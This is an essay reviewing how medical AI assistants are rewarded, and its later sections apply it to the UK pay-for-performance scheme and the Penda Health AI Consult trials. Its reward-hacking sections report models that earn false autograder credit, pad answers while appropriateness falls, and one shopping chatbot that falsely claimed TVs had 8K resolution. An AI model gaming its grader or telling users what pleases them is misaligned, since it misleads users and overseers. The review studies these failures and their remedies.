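One choice of potential turns the sequential problem into a one-step problem. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if Φ equals V\*, the long-run value of each state. The best achievable value is then zero from every state, so the assistant does not need to look ahead. The expected reward for an answer becomes Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best answer and negative for every other. An assistant that maximises only its next reward would therefore always choose the best answer. With any other potential,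 the guarantee covers only an assistant that maximises total reward over all contacts, which per-response training does not do.

So a score for one answer can in principle reward good care over years, but somebody has to know V\*. That means knowing how much better off a person will eventually be with a week of readings than without one.

### What the scorer would have to know

Clinicians who write a rubric are in effect estimating Q\* by hand. To get the estimate right, the scorer needs all the relevant information about the person. HealthBench's grader has no access to a medical record. This does limited harm if the assistant has equally little information. The assistant can then do no better than give the answer with the highest average value across all the people who might have sent the same message, and a rubric can aim for that answer too. The harm is greater when the assistant has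 more information than the grader. An assistant with the father's stroke in its memory might spend half its answer on the person's distrust of tablets, and a grader without that information would only detect that the advice about salt is missing.

Simulation removes this problem because developers can show the grader the whole case, which nobody can do for real users. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project that trains a medical agent on simulated patients, gives its grader even the facts that a patient has instructions to withhold.

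Whoever writes the criteria must also foresee what an answer will lead to. Clinicians know a good deal about what high blood pressure does to arteries but have much less evidence about which wording gets people to measure their blood pressure. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) say that theories of behaviour are often too immature to specify which prompt to send and when. Their app, HeartSteps, suggests physical activity at suitable moments. In its first study, 37 inactive adults had a 30% chance of receiving a suggestion at each of five times a day for 42 days. The suggestions had less effect on activity the longer people stayed in the study. When people had recently received many suggestions, another one helped less, and their later activity also seemed to fall.

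A score can also miss effects on later contacts, even ones that everybody expects. The second HeartSteps study enrolled people with raised blood pressure, and its immediate reward depends on the number of steps in the half hour after each decision. An algorithm that pursued only this reward might send too many suggestions, Liao and colleagues warn, since each one tends to help now and to wear people out later. Their solution was to keep a running "dosage" for each person:

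new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has just sent a suggestion

Five suggestions in one day raise the dosage from 0 to about 4.5, and after a day without any it is still 3.5. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce future activity. It is more likely to send one when the estimated probability that the immediate gain exceeds this reduction is higher. Setting the estimated reduction to zero makes the algorithm an ordinary bandit again.

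In a later HeartSteps model, *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), surveys, like notifications, reduce a user's engagement if there are too many. The researchers built 42 simulated environments from participants' data. A version that surveyed people received less reward at first than one that never did, but its total reward later grew faster because it had learned from the replies. The same may hold for an assistant that asks about blood pressure every Sunday, and the score for any single message would miss both the lost engagement and the later benefit of the replies.

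### Rewarding follow-up in the criteria

Defenders of rubrics can reasonably reply that Q\*(s, a) is itself a score for one answer, so the form of a per-response score doesn't prevent it from rewarding later benefits. If clinicians know that certain advice helps people later, they can write a criterion for it. They already do this with safety-netting, which means telling a person which changes should make them seek help, how to seek it and by when. The invented rubric for the 52-year-old, for example, gave 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care.

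Adding one criterion would also correct the ranking in the example. Suppose answer A's 0.90 came from 18 points out of 20 and answer B's 0.75 from 15. If the author adds a criterion for agreeing on a day to review the readings, and only B meets it, B scores higher than A if the criterion is worth more than 3 points. At 5 points, B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.72. The author needs to know only that an agreed day helps enough to outweigh the missing explanation, not that the return rates are 60% and 30%.

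Evidence suggests that models respond to criteria like these. Liévin and colleagues had their agent hold complete simulated consultations, which a grader scored at the end for diagnosis, management, communication and other qualities. On 200 new cases, training raised the average score for safety-netting from 4.56 to 4.92 out of 5, and for the follow-up plan from 4.52 to 4.90. The same grader was used in training, and the team reports that it is biased towards the trained model. Clinicians who did not know which model was which still preferred the trained model's management plans in 75.3% of 97 other cases.

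Scoring each answer works best at rewarding good care over time when clinicians already know what helps and a grader can recognise it in the text. It works less well for differences that no criterion captures. For example, two answers can both propose a review on Sunday, but one may bring back twice as many people because it explains why the readings matter to someone whose father had a stroke. A yes-or-no criterion for proposing a review gives both answers the same points.

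Promising follow-up is also different from doing it, which means returning to an unresolved problem or plan at a later contact. In one of Liévin and colleagues' published examples, Wendi, a simulated 33-year-old, has swollen lips. The agent asks for the exact name of her blood pressure pill, learns that she started lisinopril two weeks ago, and correctly suspects a reaction to the drug. Its written plan sends her to an emergency department and lists "red-flag education" and a visit to her primary care doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But in the conversation it never tells her which changes would be dangerous. It says that a provider will see her shortly, submits its documents and ends the encounter. In real use, that provider might do everything on the list, but the grader gives its score before anyone has done any of it.

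In *ResidencyRL*, every training consultation is a single visit. The agent never receives the results of the tests it orders, and the team did not check the agent's plans against long-term outcomes. In a separate test with three visits per patient, the trained agent did about equally well at each visit, which suggests that its skills carry over. But every case includes all three visits, so the test can't show whether the first conversation would have persuaded a patient to come back.

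A grader that reads only the text can award a point for "I'll check in with you on Sunday" even if the product has no way to send messages. Developers could tell the grader what the product can do, or they could score later conversations. For example, if the 52-year-old comes back ten days later about a sore throat, a rubric could give points for asking what happened to the readings. This would reward follow-up that the assistant actually carries out.

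But it only works for people who come back. If every conversation in a test ends with a message from the user, the test has nothing to score when the user stays silent, which is when a good doctor's surgery would phone the patient. HeartSteps doesn't have this gap, because its algorithm decides five times a day whether to send something, whatever the user does, and sending nothing counts as an action.

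### Scoring an answer by what follows it

Developers can let the conversation continue and score the result, instead of asking clinicians to foresee the effects of an answer. Shani and colleagues tested this by comparing whole conversations. One AI model taught a topic to another, and a judge given written principles of effective learning chose the better of two complete lessons. The training algorithm then calculated how much each turn had contributed to that preference. Models trained this way clearly outperformed models trained turn by turn.

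*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer using simulated later turns. A second model simulates the user and continues the conversation with the assistant for a few more exchanges. The answer's score is the average quality of the resulting conversations, which combines task success, a judge's rating of the interaction, and a penalty for length. This comes close to estimating Q\*, except that the later turns come from the current assistant rather than the best possible one.

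One of their coding examples is a real counterpart to answers A and B. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The first response immediately supplies code that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other response asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both responses scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question hadn't solved anything yet. When the score included two or three further turns, the question scored much higher.

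Training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on such scores improved its performance on writing, coding and mathematics tasks by an average of 18.5% over the best untrained version. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time. The model also learned to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it recognised 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

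A few extra turns still don't show whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulated what happens after the conversation. Their chatbot advised shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see all the product details. Ordinary training used a simulated shopper's rating at the end of the chat. In hindsight simulation, the shopper decided whether to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating.

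Liang and colleagues distinguish foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the outcome the user expects after the conversation, and the chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic. Hindsight value comes from an outcome that the simulation draws independently of what the chatbot said, so making the user too optimistic doesn't raise it. In the ordinary training runs, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the customer fell. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

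They then tested both types of chatbot with 200 people. Benefit was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
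| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a score collected at the end of the conversation would not have shown the difference. A reassuring answer about blood pressure could similarly earn a good rating.

Health is much harder to simulate than shopping, however. The simulation can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it has nowhere to look up whether a 52-year-old will take readings for a week, or what a doctor will do with them. A simulated patient's behavior is a guess based on its model's training data. If the guess is wrong, the assistant will learn to suit patients who behave differently from real ones. Training on what happened to real patients would avoid the guess, but has its own difficulties.

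### Looking ahead in medical training

*ATPO* (2026) describes several medical versions, including Savage Conversation Forests, which branches a consultation into many possible continuations so a model can learn what its early questions lead to. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) scores every step of a simulated consultation by the eventual outcome, discounted according to how much of the consultation remains.

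Rewarding the outcome does not guarantee that a model learns a good way of reaching it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three artificial tasks simple enough to calculate the best policy exactly. In the diagnosis task, an agent can ask about any of 18 possible findings before it chooses what to do. The reward is the value of that choice minus 0.03 for each question asked, so it covers everything that matters within the task.

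Training on this reward alone raised the agent's average score from 0.251 to 0.285. It also cut the number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8 per case, when the best policy asks about 3.9, and performance on high-risk cases got worse. The test included only two high-risk cases, so that result is at most an illustration. The fall in questions is better established, and it counts against expecting outcome rewards to solve the problem. Even when a reward favors a good policy in theory, training may not produce that policy. Here, the agent could easily gain a little on most cases by asking fewer questions.

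Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The average score rose to 0.313, though results from individual training runs overlapped. The share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best policy's score rose from 38% to 67%.

This extra reward resembles the potentials of Ng and colleagues but doesn't cancel out at the end. Its total over a case equals the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty left when the agent decides. An agent can therefore earn more credit by continuing to ask questions, and the best policy may change. Murphy and Saenz don't claim that the best policy stays the same, and in their dosing task the agent's behavior was sensitive to the weight on the extra reward. With a small weight, the agent asked 1.2 questions per case. With larger weights it asked 2.7 and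 4.1, while the best policy asks about 2.8. The agent trained with the middle weight asked about the right number of questions but scored slightly worse overall than one trained without any extra reward.

A model can still learn to exploit its scorer when it is trained on longer conversations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained over several turns kept gaining reward while its results on a separate test, MindEval, first improved and then declined. It picked up some of the same habits as a model trained on single responses, such as asking several questions in one message.

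Most of this work extends only to the end of one conversation. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) uses simulated users who return for several sessions and models that learn to write useful reflections after each one, but its tasks are not medical. Liévin and colleagues suggest training over several visits as a next step, along with letting the agent see how a patient responds to the treatment it prescribed.

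## What happens when a checklist becomes the target

Rewarding single answers may draw effort away from later care, so that a doctor or a model follows up less than before the reward existed. In the early 1990s, economists worked out when to expect this, and English family practice later provided a national example.

### Why rewarding one task can reduce another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines employers who can measure only part of a job. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills that exams cover and neglect curiosity and writing.

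In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and their burden depends only on the total effort. The worker enjoys working up to a point, and will do that much for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks.

Suppose a doctor is happy to spend 10 hours a week on patients with high blood pressure. Of these, t₁ hours go on taking and recording readings, which the employer can measure, and t₂ hours on following up patients' other worries, which it can't. The employer pays a bonus b for each measured hour, so the doctor maximises

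b × t₁ − (t₁ + t₂ − 10)² ÷ 2

Without a bonus, the doctor works 10 hours and will, if asked, split them evenly between readings and follow-up. With a bonus of 2 for each hour spent on readings, the doctor moves all the follow-up hours to readings, because the switch earns more and takes no extra effort. The doctor then adds hours until the effort of one more would offset the bonus, which happens at 12 hours. Time on readings has risen from 5 hours to 12, and time on follow-up has fallen from 5 to 0. If patients need both, so that their benefit is the product of the two times, t₁ × t₂, it drops from 25 to 0.

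Even a tiny bonus would have this effect, so Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage is best when an essential task is unmeasurable and competes for the same effort. The result is this extreme because hours on the two tasks are perfect substitutes. But some tasks make each other easier. A doctor who opens the record to enter a reading may notice an unanswered referral, so a bonus for readings can also increase follow-up.

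The doctor in the example does take the readings, so this problem differs from gaming, which means raising a measure without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989. Tighter exam security would have stopped her, but it would not have given any teacher a reason to encourage curiosity.

### The English precedent

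In April 2004 the National Health Service began basing part of family practices' pay on a checklist, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). It started with more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25% of practices' income (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). The share has since been as low as 8% (Srai, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025, *General practice characteristics associated with pay-for-performance in the UK*).

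Like a rubric, the QOF gave each item a weight. *Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes Management and Pay-for-Performance in the UK* lists 99 points for diabetes out of a total of 1,050, including 17 for bringing blood pressure down to 145/85, 5 for eye screening and 3 for recording whether the patient smoked. The patient-experience items listed in *Pay-for-Performance in the United Kingdom* (Gillam, Siriwardena and Steel, 2012) cover the length of consultations and access to appointments, but not whether patients saw the same doctor.

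Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of pay for performance on the quality of primary care*, followed 42 representative English practices. They collected data in 1998 and 2003, before the pay-for-performance scheme began, and again in 2005 and 2007. They used medical records to measure both rewarded and unrewarded care for asthma, diabetes and heart disease, and asked patients about access, continuity and how staff treated them.

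Care was already improving before 2004. Between 2003 and 2005 it improved faster for asthma and diabetes, but not for heart disease. By 2007 improvement had slowed for all three, and the parts of care that the scheme didn't reward had got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease. Continuity of care had been steady, but it fell as soon as the scheme began and stayed at the lower level. Patients reported no significant change in access or in how staff treated them.

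Later research broadly supports the clinical findings. Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and compared each indicator with the level projected from its earlier trend.

| Type of indicator | Median change after one year (percentage points) | Median change after three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newly rewarded | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Reward withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

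The decline in unrewarded care is small, and all 19 of those indicators come from one study. The decline was concentrated in simple tasks such as taking measurements, where the median was −4.3, while unrewarded treatments hardly changed. The review also found that when practices earned points for recording risk factors or giving smoking advice in one group of patients, they sometimes did more of it for other groups without being rewarded for it. The multitask model predicts this when doing one task makes another easier.

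Some practices probably gamed the measure too. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the payment target, and were systematically lower than readings at other times of year. Better record-keeping explains another part of the gains, and Ho and colleagues could not separate it from better care. Deaths from conditions the QOF covered fell no faster than expected from other countries' figures. Related hospital admissions fell by about 8% relative to other admissions after three years, but other programmes with the same aim may have contributed.

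### Did the checklist reduce continuity?

Members of the same team looked at continuity more closely in *Changes in Patient Experiences of Primary Care During Health Service Reforms* (Campbell, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2010). Patients reported how often they saw their usual doctor, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Between 2003 and 2007 the score fell by 6.9 points among patients with a chronic illness and by 6.7 among other adults. Ratings of communication, nursing and overall satisfaction did not change.

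The timing of the fall is less clear-cut than the 2009 result suggests. Among the chronically ill, the QOF's main focus, the average fell from 77.2 to 74.9 by 2005 and then to 70.4, so most of the fall came after 2005. Among other adults, nearly all of it had happened by then.

The QOF was not the only change that could have made it harder for patients to see their usual doctor. Since 2000 the government had wanted patients to be able to see a doctor at their practice within 48 hours, and some schemes paid practices for achieving this. A practice that keeps appointments free for whoever rings first will find it harder to keep them for a particular doctor's own patients. The 2004 contract also let practices give up responsibility for care at night and weekends, and most did. Campbell and colleagues consider part-time doctors and specialised clinics as other possible causes, but neither became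 much more common in their 42 practices. The access targets are the more convincing rival explanation. If they were responsible, the QOF was not to blame, but a measurable target, speed of access, still displaced something valuable that was not measured.

Gillam and colleagues reviewed 94 studies and judged the scheme as a whole more favourably. They found modest gains in care and some reductions in deaths and admissions. The gap in median achievement between practices in the most and least deprived areas shrank from 4% to 0.8% in three years. Fears that doctors would reduce consultations to a series of yes-or-no decisions had not come true, as far as the research showed. But doctors and nurses thought continuity of care had suffered. Researchers also could not separate the scheme's effect from that of other reforms, because there were no practices outside it to compare.

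The QOF probably displaced some unrewarded clinical care. It plausibly reduced continuity too, though this is less certain. One solution that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend may have contributed to any loss of continuity. They advise giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and practices did something similar when nurses took over more of the routine care of long-term conditions. This can leave doctors more time for complicated problems, but it also means patients see more people.

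Scotland abolished the QOF in 2016. When NHS England began its own review that year, it conceded that the scheme might be "a barrier to holistic management", according to *A pay for performance scheme in primary care*.

### Autograders that credit missing content

In AI research, a model is reward hacking when it raises its reward while moving away from what the reward was supposed to measure. It can do this by gaming a criterion or by neglecting whatever has no criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two.

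The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model Gunjal and colleagues used, on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics. One training run used GPT-4o-mini as the autograder, and another used the more accurate and expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The team counted a newly credited criterion as a false credit if all three rejected it.

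With GPT-4o-mini as the autograder, false credits rose from 39% to 65% of new credits during training. With the better autograder, they stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although its training reward was still rising.

The autograder's false credits fell into three groups of similar size: answers that met only part of a criterion, answers credited for something they never stated, and answers that matched only the criterion's general topic. In the blood-pressure rubric, for instance, an answer that asked about symptoms but not medicines might still get the 5 points for asking about both.

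An experiment in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that most answers kept their credit for a criterion even after losing the content it required. The experiment took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the required content, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. They gave credit more often, in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, when the general remarks were deleted and the required content was kept.

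One false credit can reverse what a model learns from an answer. In the earlier example of four answers to the blood-pressure question, the one that scored 0.75 beat the group's average of 0.60, so training made it more likely. Suppose 5 of its 15 points were for a question it didn't include. Its score should then have been 0.50 and the average about 0.54, so training should have made the answer less likely.

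### Medical models that score higher and answer worse

A more accurate autograder reduces gaming, but it can't reward qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three strong models judge answers from an untrained model and from one trained with the better autograder. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions, but without them they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

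The rubrics may explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. This seems to fit the multitask model, with completeness as the measured task, though the team stresses that its evidence on the cause is only correlational. The team also trained each version only once.

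*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points. Its researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, and scored it on HealthBench for coverage, the usual rubric score, and for appropriateness. The appropriateness score used separate physician-written criteria that were not part of training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

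The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. The team edited answers from the untrained model to see what the reward encouraged. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

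Answer length was not the main cause, since making the answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1. Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, so that none in a group counted unless all were met raised appropriateness to 34.9. That recovered about a third of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that important criteria are missing, could still explain much of the rest.

### Remedies, and whether they reach later contacts

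*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that sorts a checklist into two to five groups. Each group gets a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. In the blood-pressure rubric, asking about medicines might share a group with explaining when to seek urgent care. The answer that did only one of these would lose all the group's points and, ignoring the negative criterion, score 0.50 instead of 0.75.

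Training with ProRubric brought appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, because the groups' scores are still added together. A simpler method, training the model to imitate example answers with no reward, brought appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. But performance dropped elsewhere, for instance on a medical exam, where the score fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

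The researchers also tried penalizing the model for diverging from the original model, which roughly corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the bonus. The penalty restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model learned little from the rubric.

Fan and Yoon try to prevent false credit by having the autograder give three marks for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest mark counts. Their method also rewrites vague criteria during training, and it raised scores on the hard version of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that a model can't settle on a template. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed software checks where possible and shows the autograder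 only the text it needs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on detection. It plants known biases in an autograder to see how models learn to exploit them.

Another option is to stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model's own probabilities that peaks close to the point where real improvement ends. Stopping there can limit gaming that grows during training, as it did in their runs. It would help less with the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, because appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

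All these remedies make the score describe the answer more accurately, and they would improve some follow-up. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, a small tube that keeps an artery open. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived, but the autograder gave it credit for saying only that guidelines differ between regions. Under the stricter marking, the model would have to ask to earn credit. Similarly, a ProRubric group could withhold credit for "let's review this on Sunday" unless the answer also explained which readings to bring.

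But neither method's reward includes the patient's reply or whether anyone came back on Sunday. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lists multi-turn conversations as a next step.

### How far the comparison with doctors goes

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI. In their version, a quality has a true value w and a weight r in the evaluation, and λ is the share of the AI's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The AI acts as if a measured quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the unmeasured quality counts half as much as the measured one. They conclude that if an evaluation leaves out a quality, the AI will neglect it to some degree.

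Their proof assumes that effort on one quality never improves another, which rules out the spillovers that Ho and colleagues found among British practices. It also assumes a fixed amount of effort, which fits a ten-minute consultation better than it fits a model. A model can write another paragraph with almost no extra effort, and the trained models did, producing answers up to four times as long. The reader's attention is still limited. A parent with a feverish baby may stop reading before the referral, even if the model didn't sacrifice anything to write the rest.

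Doctors and models also differ in motivation. The QOF controlled at most a quarter of practices' income, and doctors kept their professional standards and expected to see the same patients again. A model has tendencies from its earlier training, which may include asking good questions, but further training can overwrite them. Training also involves a much more intensive search for weaknesses in a measure. The models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried eight answers to each question, so they could find an autograder's blind spots by chance, without anything like an intention to cheat.

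The comparison with England is weakest for continuity. English doctors could see their own patients again, and may have done so less often because other work paid better. A model trained on single answers has no second contact with a patient, but the training could make it less likely to prepare for one, for example by asking for readings or suggesting a review. Developers can check this more easily than England could, since they can keep a copy of the model from before the training and test both versions on the same patients. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made this before-and-after comparison only for single answers.

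## Whether better clinical decisions improved patients' health

A process measure is only worth improving if patients end up healthier. Two large studies at Penda Health, which runs affordable primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, measured both experts' ratings of care and what happened to patients afterwards. They test whether better-rated decisions lead to better health. They can't show how people respond to a chatbot's advice, because the AI tool they tested checks clinicians' work and patients never see it.

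### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship and usually works without a doctor. As the officer fills in the electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check for mistakes, but the officer still makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is optional advice to read. A red pop-up warns of a safety problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

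OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia but whose clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. After a prompt from AI Consult, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. The team included OpenAI staff, and OpenAI funded the study. The team asked 108 physicians to rate the records of 5,666 visits from 1 to 5 without telling them that an AI tool was involved. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

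After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking a history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The drop in treatment errors amounts to one avoided in every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, though only about 39% answered. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet fewer than one in 20 of the patients who answered were still unwell. Most of these errors evidently don't stop people recovering in the short term, so preventing one will rarely change what a patient says on the phone.

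Whether patients sought care elsewhere was an even worse guide to the quality of their care. Of those given an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. An evaluation that treated going elsewhere as a sign of bad care would have scored inappropriate prescribing as better.

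### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial at 16 Penda clinics with patients' health as the main outcome (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

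The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

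The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. When officers had AI, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, where a value below 1 favours AI. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.55 to 1.08. This range includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare usefully, at 14 with AI and 17 without.

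### Why the raw and adjusted results point different ways

The raw percentage of treatment failures was slightly lower in the group without AI, and the AI group had eight more failures, but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, a figure that comes from the adjusted odds ratio.

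Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the likeliest cause is that the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and some officers saw far more patients than others. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics that supplied many AI patients, the raw totals will make AI look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

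| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic P | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Q | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 28 of 1,200 (2.3%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by estimating a separate baseline for each clinic and each officer. The officer baselines matter too, because there were only 196 failures in total and one busy officer with an unlucky run could noticeably change that number.

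The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is imprecise. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

### High blood pressure and diabetes

About 60% of the patients had an infection or a fever, which usually gets better or worse within days. Treating high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes takes longer. Someone has to suspect the condition, confirm it, start treatment and see the patient again. The trial recorded the first of these steps:

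| Step | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37–1.23) |
| Classified as at risk of diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78–0.98) |
| Tested for diabetes if at risk | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 0.84 (0.56–1.26) |
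| Started treatment if diagnosed with diabetes | 24 of 32 (75%) | 25 of 33 (76%) | 0.80 (0.01–59.3) |

AI improved none of these steps. The only statistically significant difference was in diabetes risk, where officers with AI identified fewer people. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes, which would take them out of the at-risk group. The numbers diagnosed were nearly equal, at 32 and 33, which doesn't support this explanation, although they may leave out people with an existing diagnosis. The team also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so the difference may be due to chance.

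The low figures in both groups matter more than the differences between them. Only about one in 20 people at risk of diabetes had a test, and about one in five with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of those who didn't start treatment may rightly have begun with changes to diet and exercise. But AI Consult works only during a visit, so if the officer sends someone home to think about tablets, the tool can't check a month later what they decided.

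Neither study tested the tool on patients already in regular long-term care. Korom and colleagues left out Penda's blood pressure programme, and the trial excluded planned wellness visits.

### Explaining the gap between ratings and health

AI Consult may have done nothing for patients' health, but the trial can't establish that because it was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Alastair Denniston, another author, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical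 reasoning may hardly change outcomes.

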